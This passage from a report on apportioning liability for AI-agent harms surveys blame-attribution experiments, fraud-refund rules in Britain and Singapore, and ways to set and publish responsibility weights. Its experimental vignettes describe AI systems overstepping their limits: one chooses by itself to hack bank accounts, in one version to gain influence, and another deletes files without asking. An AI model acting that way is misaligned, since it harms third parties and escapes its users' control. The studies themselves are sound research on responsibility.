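| Compulsory insurance for the deployer | Insurer | Insured deployers, through their premiums |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Contributing companies, unless the fund recovers the money |

Naming the developer might therefore achieve little unless legislators also make such clauses void, as Colorado has done for discrimination.

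Legislators could prevent further disputes by barring the party that pays from recovering money from the others. The nuclear conventions come close to this, since an operator can generally recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it. This saves legal costs, but a careless supplier pays little. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would instead have let an operator that had paid recover money from other operators in proportion to their responsibility. Under that rule, the customer would no longer have to wait while the companies argued, but the companies would still have to settle how much of the 1 million dollars each should bear.

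## How do people divide the blame, and do they agree?

Companies that cannot agree on how to divide a loss may have to let a jury decide. Psychologists and computer scientists have recently begun to describe invented accidents involving AI to ordinary people, like those who serve on juries, and ask them who was to blame.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with native English speakers from the UK and the US. In the basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. Each rating was on a separate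 scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings for Brown and the AI did not have to add up to 100.

On average, the first 50 participants rated the AI 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, and rated Brown 42 and 45. They most often explained their ratings by mentioning intent and foreseeability, followed by autonomy and norm-breaking.

### Who chose the hack

In a second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. These were the average ratings:

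| Version | Brown: cause | AI: cause | Brown: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the hack. In the third version, Brown had only told the AI that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. Participants still blamed him about as much as when he had asked it for money. People like them might also blame the user in the database case, who, unlike Brown in that version, asked the agent to do something.

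Another 160 people read stories in which Brown and the AI had swapped roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Putting the two experiments together shows how much blame a person and an AI got for the same conduct:

| Conduct | Blame for a person | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacking the bank on instruction | 87 | 47 |
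| Asking the other for money | 50 | 26 |
| Choosing to hack the bank when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The person always got at least 20 points more blame than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suspect that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, since a person can refuse an order to rob a bank. No version of the story had people in both roles, so these experiments can't show whether participants who blame an AI less blame someone else more.

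### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to two of the stories, with about 80 participants for each. In the story where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it to stay ahead of competitors. In the story where Brown only asks for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to watch it.

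| | Ordered hack: cause | Ordered hack: blame | Ordered hack: foresight | AI's choice: cause | AI's choice: blame | AI's choice: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 86 | 88 | 71 | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 53 | 73 | 68 | 61 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 62 |

When the AI chose the hack, adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, Brown, from 51 to 38 for cause and from 50 to 36 for blame. The AI's ratings fell by only 5 or 6 points, which could easily be chance. When Brown ordered the hack himself, neither of his ratings fell. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans.

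The evidence that Brown's ratings fell is not very strong. Both drops only just reached statistical significance, and the stories differed in other ways. The version without the developer mentioned Brown's political campaign, which may have made him look worse. The first experiment left the campaign out, and he got 42 for cause and 45 for blame. Measured from those ratings, the drops are only 4 and 9 points. But the version with the developer made Brown look careless for leaving the AI alone, which should have raised his ratings.

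The results for the developer are clearer. Participants rated its blame at 82 when it had failed to test properly and 78 when it had tested, found the danger and ignored it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did not blame the developer less for being ignorant of the danger, whereas a rule that covers only known dangers would reward that ignorance.

In the last experiment, 160 people read a version of the same hack that left out the developer and described the AI as a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried out the transfers. When the AI had chosen the hack, the tool got 79 for blame, the model 70 and Brown 28. Brown had got 45 and 50 in the first two experiments, where he behaved the same way but the AI was a single system. Participants seem to have spread the blame over however many parts the story listed, so a lawyer might help a careless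 user just by describing the agent's components in detail.

Participants rated the components, not the people who made them, so the tool's high rating may not apply to the volunteer tool maker in the database case, whose program carried out the deletion. None of the five experiments included a deployer separate from the developer and the user.

### When the AI cannot bear fault

A court cannot assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame one have to assign that fault elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues tested where people assign it in a study of 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant read two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Unlike Carro and Lagnado's ratings, these percentages had to add up to 100.

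In one case similar to the database case, the owner of an electronics store shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The store owner manages the server but doesn't label the files, and ignores two emails recommending a free backup. The neighbour gives an AI the password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website. To free up space, the AI deletes old orders without asking, most of them the store's.

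About 36 per cent of the jurors put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm. In the server case, 37 per cent of answers blamed the AI, compared with 10 per cent in a case where the AI's diet plan was safe and a friend's advice to fast caused the harm. One juror put 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted files on the AI and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company was not directly involved. Another gave the AI 35 per cent but noted that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

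Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. They illustrate the results with three jurors who had given identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
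| Second answer, juror P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first measure is how many of the AI's 15 points of fault "leaked", meaning they went to the victim or the user. It is based on the assumption that the company should take over all of its AI's fault, as P167 decided. P099 leaked 8 points, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. P033 leaked all 15 and moved another 10 points away from the company.

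The second measure is stricter about what counts as a leak. It assumes that everyone's share grows in proportion once the AI is gone, so the victim's 10 per cent becomes 10/85, or about 12 per cent, the company's share becomes 47 per cent and the user's becomes 41 per cent. These are exactly the shares P099 gave. By this measure, only P033's answer shows a leak, because it gave both the victim and the user more than their proportional shares.

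Of the 97 answers that had put fault on the AI, 73 per cent leaked by the first measure. The second measure excludes two answers that had put all the fault on the AI, because they left no proportions to preserve. By that measure, 27 per cent of the remaining 95 leaked. The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer fully for its AI, much as an employer answers for its staff. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to that view, and someone who rejects it has no reason to object to P099's answer.

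Even some of the 27 per cent may simply have changed their minds. Every juror learned that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much the answers would have changed anyway. But the effect could be expensive for victims. If each party bore its own percentage of a 1 million dollar loss, P167's second answer would leave the company owing 550,000 dollars and the victim bearing 100,000. Under P033's second answer, the company would owe 300,000 dollars and the victim would bear 250,000.

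### When jurors can see the money

In a third round, the jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and a calculator showed the amounts as they typed. Some jurors saw only rules under which payments change gradually with fault. Others saw a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing once their own fault reaches 50 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues expected some of these jurors to adjust their percentages to help the victim.

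Jurors who had learned of a threshold rarely changed their percentages enough to cross it. They did so in 10 of 258 answers, and nine of those changes helped the victim. Jurors who had not learned of a threshold crossed the same lines in 3 of 131 answers. No single rule had a detectable effect. With all four rules combined, the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold rose by about 4 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty extended almost to zero.

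The experiment may understate the temptation, because only 137 of the 258 answers started in the range where jurors had the most reason to change their answer. Also, joint and several liability, one of the rules in the experiment, matters most to a victim when a party is too poor to pay, and the jurors did not know whether any party was.

None of the jurors who crossed a threshold and explained themselves mentioned the rule or its effect on payments. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which raised the victim's recovery from nothing to 51,000 dollars, but gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share too. This juror now assumed that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story had not mentioned. A third decided that the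 victim could not have foreseen the leak after all. A few had explained their earlier answers in detail but left the explanation box empty this time.

These explanations may be sincere, since people notice new things when they reread a case. But if jurors sometimes change their findings to get the payment they want, their percentages reflect more than what they think happened. Similarly, an investigator who disliked the result of the agreed weights could raise or lower an entry in the responsibility tensor.

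### How far people agree

Average blame ratings leave out a great deal of disagreement. When Brown, the user, had only asked for money and the developer had not tested properly, participants gave the developer an average of 82 for blame (standard deviation 23) and Brown 36 (standard deviation 34). The ratings of Brown varied more than if they had been spread evenly over the whole scale, which would give a standard deviation of about 29.

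The mock jurors' views on cause, duty and ability were a much better guide to which party would get more fault than to how much each would get. Before dividing the fault, the jurors answered yes or no to whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties that a juror thought had caused the harm unintentionally. If the juror thought one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm, that party got at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent by chance. But when a juror had given the same answers about both parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

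The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also agreed most about who was primarily responsible for addressing a risk and less about who was moderately responsible. Some of this agreement may come from the method, since the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings over three rounds. Disagreement about the middle of the scale makes a large financial difference in a compensation dispute, because a "moderately" responsible party might owe 10 per cent of the loss or 30 per cent.

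Some of the disagreement is about whether it makes sense to blame a machine at all. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, of how people react to harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants who thought machines could be suitable targets of blame blamed the AI as much as they blamed its designers and users, while the others did not blame it. Participants blamed designers more when a decision seemed unfair and users more when it seemed harmful, but neither perception made much difference to how much they blamed the AI. More facts about an accident would probably not settle whether the AI should be blamed.

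### Other countries and other roles

The experiments on bank hacking and mock juries included only people in the UK and the US, so they can't show whether people with different cultural outlooks divide blame differently. Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) compared 103 people in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. It adapted Sparrow's story of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In this version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot was either a human or an AI.

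In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. On average, they assigned the general and the pilot about the same total responsibility in both versions. People therefore seem to shift some of the blame from a machine to the person in charge of it, at least in an army. But participants still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot.

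The differences between countries were small. The AI pilot's advantage over the human pilot was about twice as large in Germany as in the US. Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible even when the pilot was human, while Americans and Germans did so only when it was an AI. A Japanese jury might therefore be harsher than an American or German one on a deployer whose employee had approved an agent's mistake, but people's judgments about a war crime are a poor guide to how they would judge a deleted database.

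Kneer and Christen had about 50 people for each version in each country, so they could also have missed moderate differences. They point out that all three societies are educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. We can't tell from their results whether people in Kenya would agree with the proposal in African policy papers that developers should pay.

The setting of the accident may matter at least as much as the country. Carro and Lagnado review earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed AI and humans about equally in health care, and blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision on a farm.

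There is even less evidence on whether developers, deployers, users and victims divide blame differently. Experts and the public both hold developers highly responsible, but the experts judged who should address a future risk, while the public, in experiments, judged who was to blame for a past harm. The experts also counted capability as part of responsibility, which favours assigning responsibility to large developers.

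A better test would ask people who build, sell and use agents, and people whom agents have harmed, to divide the blame for the same accident. Experimenters could also ask people to judge their own responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined approving loans with either an AI or a colleague, then divided the responsibility for a bad outcome between themselves and their partner. A similar experiment could ask people to imagine being the deployer and then the customer.

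### From what people think to what is right

Judgements like these can correct factual claims in philosophical arguments. Sparrow wrote that people typically baulk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. But Kneer and Christen's participants as a whole rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, even though they were asked separately whether it had caused the deaths.

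Studies of how people divide blame can also help legislators predict how a rule will work. If jurors tend to move an AI's fault to victims, legislators can tell them to assign it to the company instead, or take that decision away from them. Nguyen and colleagues would apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users. They admit this does not help when people move the AI's fault only to the victim, as they did in 24 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI.

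It is much harder to infer whom people should blame from whom they do blame. The philosopher John Danaher argued that people want to punish somebody for serious harm, and that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment. He called the result a retribution gap. According to Kneer and Christen, people could then mistakenly blame a designer who took every precaution, or excuse a careless one by blaming the robot. A company could encourage the second mistake by talking about what its agent "decided". Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions whether a desire to punish is any guide to what we should do.

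Brown cannot deserve less blame just because someone describes the AI as two components, so at least some of the judgements in the experiments must be mistaken. The participants' view that a careless developer bears serious blame is more reliable, because it held whether the user was innocent or malicious, and experts answering a different question reached a similar view. That is some reason to reject a division of responsibility that excuses such a developer, but it doesn't establish whether the developer should pay 40 per cent or 70.

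Averaging everyone's answers would not necessarily divide the blame fairly. If half the public assigns a user no blame and the other half assigns 70 out of 100, the average is 35, which both halves would consider wrong.

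## Who should set the weights when the parties disagree?

Surveys of the public can't supply the weights for the responsibility tensor, so some person or institution has to choose them. A lot of money depends on the choice. In the earlier example, moving one percentage point of weight from Standards to Regulation shifted 4,000 dollars from the developer to the deployer. The parties could set the weights by contract, or leave them to a standards body, a regulator, a court, or a panel that includes people whom agents may harm.

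### Five candidates

In a contract, the stronger party's values usually prevail, and the standard terms described earlier mostly favour the developer. A victim outside the contract has no say in its terms. Legislators can protect weaker parties by voiding unfair clauses, as Colorado has done for discrimination.

A standards body, where experts agree on technical rules, would probably choose weights that suit the companies able to send staff to its meetings. Those staff know a great deal about how agents fail, but they may give Standards a high weight because they write the standards. A deployer with ten employees can hardly spare one for years of meetings, and few future victims know they have a reason to attend. Reserving seats for consumer groups would help if someone paid for their time.

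A regulator would tend to set weights that follow the government's priorities, which may include attracting AI companies. Weaker parties can respond to the regulator's consultations, and courts can usually review its decisions. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that institutions should assign responsibility to individuals, much as they already influence each person's share of wealth, provided they do so fairly. But a regulator can bind only the companies within its reach, so a Californian developer might ignore weights set in Kenya.

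A court would apply the values of its judge or jurors, who have no stake in the result. The victim gets a hearing only if it can afford a lawsuit, and by then each party knows which weights would favour it. If the weights aren't known until the verdict, they can't influence how carefully a company tests its model.

A panel that includes affected people would consider victims' values from the start, but how much those values counted would depend on who picked the members. Members without technical knowledge might defer to the developer's engineers, so they would need their own advisers and access to the evidence. A company could ignore the panel's decision unless a regulator or court adopted it.

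There is a good case for choosing the weights before any harm occurs. A deployer doesn't know then whether it will breach a regulation or fall short of a professional standard, so it has less reason to favour one dimension over the other. It may still prefer weights that suit it, because it probably knows where it is weak and knows that it will be judged as a deployer.

### Accepting the same rule for different reasons

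The philosopher John Rawls considered a similar problem for whole societies: how people with deeply different moral and religious views can live under rules they all accept.

Wide reflective equilibrium is one method for working out what you think. You start with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and compare both with broader theories about morality and the world. Where they conflict, you revise whichever seems weakest, and you continue until everything fits together. Suppose you believe that companies should pay only for harm they could have controlled, but also that the customer in the database case should get its money back even if no company could have prevented the loss. You might give up your judgment about the customer, or decide that control matters for blame but not for compensation.

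The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted people to start from judgments made calmly, with good information, and with nothing to gain or lose from the result. The parties to a dispute over 1 million dollars don't meet the last condition.

The other idea is overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral views accept the same rules, each for their own reasons. Someone who thinks people should get what they deserve might want a heavy weight on Standards because careless companies deserve to pay. A consequentialist might want the same weight because it encourages testing. Rawls distinguished this from a compromise that people accept only because of their bargaining positions. Such a compromise may collapse when one side becomes stronger.

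It is unclear how often such a consensus can exist. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, notes that Rawls did not examine this in detail. *Interventions at the end of life* mentions a further worry, that the shared ground becomes definite only if someone covertly introduces controversial values.

### Doorn's two workshops

Doorn tried these ideas in two workshops, each with eight participants. They discussed and voted anonymously on computers, which made it harder for senior people to put pressure on others. In both workshops, being responsible meant having to see that a task gets done, and nobody had to decide who should pay for past harm.

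*A Rawlsian Approach to Distribute Responsibilities in Networks* (Doorn, 2009) uses an invented case from engineering courses. A town sells its dried sewage sludge to farmers as fertiliser. David Jackson, a junior engineer at a local chip factory, finds with a new test that the factory sometimes releases slightly too much arsenic and lead. The official test does not show this, and the managers don't want to tell the town.

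The participants included experts in water treatment, computing and public policy, a consultant, and representatives of a water board and an engineers' institute. They scored how responsible each character was for each task, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). They then discussed what responsibility requires, debated their disagreements and scored again. These are some of their scores, sorted from lowest to highest:

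| Character and task | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Collins, who runs the factory: tell the authorities about the flawed test | 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| David Jackson: improve the test | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Diane Collins: improve the test | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The media: inform the farmers | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

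The discussion brought the participants close to agreement that Collins should tell the authorities, and led them to assign Jackson less responsibility for the test. Those who had debated Jackson's task changed their scores more than the others did. But the group ended up split four to four on the last two questions in the table.

All eight members of the group thought that responsibility requires freedom, competence, knowledge and an opportunity to act. Six thought it also requires that the task be part of the person's job. Most asked what they could fairly expect of each character, while two started from the tasks and looked for someone to do each one. The group did not reach a consensus, even though none of them had a personal stake in the outcome.

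The other workshop involved a real project, which Doorn (2010) describes in *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks*. Twelve small and medium-sized companies, several universities and three research centres were developing sensors to monitor patients with a chronic lung disease at home. Eight engineers from the project had to assign tasks such as deciding how secure the system should be and dealing with the law on patients' data.

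Doorn explains in a fuller account that they had three rival ideas about how to assign the tasks. Some wanted to divide the work fairly, some wanted to give each task to whoever was best equipped for it, and others cared most about involving the patients. Before the discussion, they assigned the tasks to many different parts of the project, and some thought certain tasks fell outside it. Afterwards, they assigned more tasks to the project's managers and clinical partners, and left few outside the project. They also agreed that the work should move towards experiments with a prototype, and the project soon held a meeting to plan them.

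Even so, some took the result to mean that ethical questions were everyone's job, while others thought the managers or clinical partners had to coordinate the work. Doorn concludes that a full overlapping consensus was probably too much to ask for.

The workshop provides some evidence that people can agree on who should do what without agreeing on why. Participants with different moral outlooks sometimes assigned the tasks in the same way, while some with similar outlooks assigned them differently. But there was no comparison group, so an ordinary meeting might have worked as well. Only one of the eight participants came from the clinical research centre, so the engineers may have agreed partly on giving the work to someone else.

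### Rivals and absent victims

The companies in the sensor project did not yet have to compete. Doorn recognises that cooperation could become strategic if the partners were rivals or had conflicting loyalties. A developer that saves money with each percentage point of responsibility it avoids has a reason to defend weights that favour it, even if it doesn't believe they are right. Anonymous voting, which protected junior researchers in the project, would also let a company exaggerate without embarrassment.

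The method works even less well when victims are absent. According to Doorn, its result is justified only if everyone affected takes part, or at least someone who represents their interests. No patients attended the workshop, and participants admitted that the project had involved users only weakly. The customer in the database case could not have taken part as a victim before the accident, but other businesses with valuable records could have represented its interests.

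Countries that share a river have stronger conflicts of interest, because those upstream can pollute water that those downstream need. *Allocating responsibility for environmental risks* (Doorn, 2017) compares four rivers that the Netherlands shares with its neighbours. In November 1986, chemicals washed into the Rhine when firefighters fought a blaze at the Swiss company Sandoz. Within 15 months, the five Rhine countries signed a plan to restore the river. Each country could choose how to meet the plan's goals, and by the early 1990s the countries had met most of them. The Dutch minister leading the talks had refused to blame the other countries and praised Switzerland for what it had already done to prevent pollution.

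The Dutch tried to make a deal with Belgium over two rivers, the Scheldt and the Meuse. Belgium could dredge the Scheldt to improve access to the port of Antwerp, and in return the Dutch could set standards for the water flowing into their country. The negotiators overlooked Wallonia, a Belgian region that would have to reduce its pollution and would gain nothing, and cooperation proved difficult.

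Parties with opposed interests can sometimes agree on how to divide responsibility. But the Rhine countries had a joint commission dating from 1950, good measurements of the pollution and an angry public. A new deployment chain has no such history, and its victims are in much the same position as Wallonia.

### Two rules that fixed the shares in advance

Regulators in Britain and Singapore decided how companies should share the losses from fraud without waiting for the companies to agree. In Britain, criminals often trick people into sending money to accounts they control. The victim's bank sends the payment, and another firm receives it. Under the old arrangements, only the sending firm refunded victims, according to Finextra's *PSR stands firm over reimbursement model for APP fraud*.

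Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) has required the firm that sends a payment to refund most fraud victims within five business days, and has let it recover half of the refund from the firm that received the payment. The sending firm can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it has to prove the negligence. It can't refuse vulnerable customers on grounds of negligence.

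The split is equal, whichever firm was more careless. In a presentation to the industry, the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) explained that equal shares would give both firms a reason to invest in preventing fraud.

When the Payment Systems Regulator consulted on the plan, consumer groups supported it, but many firms warned that customers would be less careful if they expected refunds, according to the regulator's summary of the responses. UK Finance (2022), the banks' trade body, wanted a clearer definition of a scam and pointed out that the law gave firms no clear way to return money to one another. Finextra reported that industry lobbyists later asked for a delay and for the maximum refund to be cut from £415,000 to £30,000. The rule started on time, with a maximum of £85,000.

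Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that people lost about 21 per cent less to APP scams in the rule's first year than in 2023. This reduction of £73 million a year exceeded the firms' estimated extra costs of £44 million to £56 million. Firms refunded 65 per cent of losses, up from 54 per cent. The rule affected every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms for comparison. But losses fell most at the firms that previously had the most fraud, and the rule's new incentive was clearest for incoming payments, where receiving firms now had to pay. A share can apparently change behaviour even if nobody calculated it from evidence about fault.

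Some losses fall outside the rule, such as many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms refunded 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims in the first 18 months, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that customers had become significantly less careful. Critics still call the system an "expensive refund mechanism" that does not stop scams at their source, according to Payment Expert (2026). Many scams start on social media or by phone, but the rule assigns no share of the refunds to technology and telecom companies. The regulator says in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that these companies must do their part too.

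Singapore has given telecom companies a share of the responsibility for phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake message or website to get a customer's login details and then takes money from the account. Under the Shared Responsibility Framework, which the central bank and the IMDA introduced in December 2024, banks must, among other things, delay risky transactions from a newly activated security device and alert customers to payments. Telecom companies must block certain suspicious text messages. After a public consultation, the two agencies added a duty on banks to watch for sudden withdrawals that could empty an account.

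The framework considers the parties in a fixed order. The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money. If it broke one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company broke one of its own, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

Suppose that regulators applied these rules to the developer and the deployer in the database case, without a cap and with the deployer in the bank's place:

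| Who broke a duty | British-style split | Singaporean-style order |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | Each pays 500,000 dollars | Deployer pays 1 million |
| Only the developer | Each pays 500,000 dollars | Developer pays 1 million |
| Neither | Each pays 500,000 dollars | Customer bears 1 million |

The British approach puts the victim's compensation first, but it makes a careful company pay for a careless one. The Singaporean approach spares careful companies, but the customer may get nothing, and the outcome depends heavily on who writes the list of duties.

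An equal split was probably easier to introduce for banks than it would be for AI companies. Most banks both send and receive payments. If a bank sends £10 million in refundable scam payments a year and receives the same amount, it pays £10 million whether the split is 50:50 or 70:30. A company that only develops models would always pay the developer's share, so it would oppose any increase in that share.

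For harm to outsiders, the best choice is probably a regulator that must hear from a panel of affected people before it sets the weights. The panel could speak up when the industry lobbies for lower payments, and the regulator could enforce the result. Companies with enough bargaining power could still divide the cost differently among themselves after the victim was paid.

### Combining opposed weights

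The regulator or panel would still have to combine several opinions into one set of weights. In the sewage case, Doorn used the median, or middle score, because the scores only rank degrees of responsibility, and the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. With eight scores, the median is halfway between the middle two. On whether the media should inform the farmers, the final median was 2, "partly responsible". None of the eight had chosen 2, so the median doesn't represent their views well, and neither does the average of about 1.9.

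Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose Practice has a fixed weight of 0.2, and Standards and Regulation share the rest. The developer sincerely thinks Standards should weigh 0.3, while the deployer thinks it should weigh 0.5. The average is 0.4, so with the entries used earlier, the developer owes 280,000 dollars. If the developer instead claims that Standards should weigh nothing, the average falls to 0.25. The developer then owes only 220,000 dollars, and the deployer has to pay the other 60,000.

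The deployer can respond by claiming that Standards should weigh 0.8, the maximum, which brings the average back to 0.4. Both companies then owe what they would have owed if both had been honest, but their stated weights no longer show what either believes.

Taking the median of three opinions would remove this incentive. If the customers' representative proposes 0.45, the median is 0.45 whether the companies answer honestly or go to opposite extremes. But this makes the representative's opinion decisive, so both companies would try to influence who is chosen.

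The median also causes problems when there are several weights to set. If three panel members each give a weight of 0.6 to a different dimension and 0.2 to the other two, the median for every dimension is 0.2, so the weights add up to only 0.6. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives each dimension a weight of one third, which no member proposed.

The parties could instead try to agree directly on the shares, much as the engineers in the sensor project agreed on tasks for different reasons. Someone who gives Standards, Practice and Regulation weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would assign the developer 28 per cent, and so would someone who gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. They could agree on the developer's share without discussing weights, but they would still disagree about the deployer's, which would be 38 per cent under one set of weights and 30 per cent under the other.

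If the parties can't agree, an arbitrator could ask each side for a complete set of weights and pick the more reasonable one without changing it. American baseball uses this method to settle some disputes over players' pay. A company that proposes extreme weights could lose to a more moderate proposal. But the choice depends on the arbitrator's view of what is reasonable, so the parties would first have to agree on an arbitrator.

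## Does writing the weights down make value choices visible and contestable?

Publishing a set of weights may help parties argue more productively, even if they can't agree on the weights. Hu and colleagues make this point in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, in reply to critics who expect endless conflict between parties with incompatible values. They concede that nobody can claim a weighting is legitimate for everyone. But they argue that recording the weights makes disagreements about values "legible and contestable", whereas an unexplained verdict hides them.

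A value choice is visible if people can find it, and contestable if the people it affects can challenge it in a way that can change the result. A choice can be visible without being contestable. For example, anyone can read OpenAI's terms of service, but hardly any consumer can change them.

### What published weights show

In the database case, weights of 0.6 for Standards and 0.2 each for Practice and Regulation gave the developer a share of 0.36 and the deployer 0.30. If Practice stays at 0.2 and Standards falls below 0.525, the deployer's share becomes the larger one. Anyone with the table of entries can work this out and ask why Standards has a weight of 0.6 and not 0.5. Critics would have much less to contest if a jury announced 36 and 30 per cent without giving reasons.

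The weights also set how much each kind of failure counts relative to the others. Here, lowering a company's entry on Standards by 0.1 cancels out an increase of 0.3 on Regulation. Someone who thinks breaking a regulation is worse than falling short of a professional standard can object to that ratio.

But a reader who sees only the weights, and not the entries, can't tell which company they favour. A weight of 0.6 on Standards helps the deployer only because the developer did worse on that dimension.

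### What the weights leave hidden

Suppose the investigators keep the weights but reconsider the Standards entries. They lower the developer's from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise the deployer's from 0.2 to 0.4. The developer's share becomes

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.24,

and the deployer's becomes 0.42. The order has reversed although nobody touched a weight. To get the same two shares with the original entries, the investigators would have had to move 30 percentage points of weight from Standards to Regulation, which readers would probably notice. Even a change of 0.05 in each Standards entry, to 0.45 and 0.25, is enough to make the two companies' shares equal.

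New evidence or a different view of what companies owe one another might justify such a change. One investigator may consider the developer's skipped tests a serious lapse, while another thinks that an industry recommendation isn't an obligation and that the deployer should have asked for test results. They can agree on every fact and still enter different numbers. Hu and colleagues accept that people have to decide questions of foreseeability, authority and obligation before anyone can fill in the table, but a reader may mistake the resulting entries for findings of fact.

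The scale for each dimension works like a second weight. If a scoring guide reserved Regulation entries above 0.5 for deliberate breaches, and investigators therefore halved all their entries on that dimension, a published weight of 0.6 would have the effect of 0.3. The Human Development Index, which combines countries' life expectancy, education and income, has the same problem. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh (2004), in *Composite Indices of Human Well-being*, point out that its scale for life expectancy started at 25 years, but that 30 would have been equally defensible. Starting at 30 would spread the countries' health scores further apart and so change their overall ranking.

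The choice of dimensions can matter in ways that the weights don't reveal. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, publishes weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for its three main parts. Its audit found that the share of low-carbon energy affected the rankings more than any other indicator, which readers couldn't tell from those three weights. Overlap between dimensions can also hide how much a factor counts. When investigators count the same breach under both Law and Regulation, it has more influence than either weight shows.

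Even adding the dimensions up is a value choice, because a sum lets good conduct on one dimension make up for bad conduct on another. If the investigators instead judged each party by its worst dimension and rescaled the results to add up to 1, the weights would have no effect. The deployer, whose worst entry is 0.6, would bear 38 per cent of the responsibility, and the developer, whose worst entry is 0.5, would bear 31 per cent. Gabbuti and Vecchi show that the choice of formula also matters when measuring living standards. With the same data, dimensions and weights, different versions of the Human Development Index lead to different accounts of how Italians' lives changed from 1861 to 2016.

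Publishing the weights makes value choices only partly visible, because it exposes one kind of choice and may draw attention away from the others. Investigators could expose most of the others by also publishing the entries, the reasons for them, the scoring guide and the formula.

### What a challenge needs

Suppose the tool maker finds a value choice that it rejects. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge to an automated decision can fail:

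1. The person doesn't know why the decision went against them.
2. They know the reason but have no evidence with which to test it.
3. They have evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. A reviewer will hear them but has no clear standard for deciding who is right.
5. They win, and nothing changes.

Publishing the weights mainly helps with the first of these problems. In the database case, a challenger would need the following:

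| Requirement | What published weights contribute |
|---|---|
| Standing, or a right to object | Nothing |
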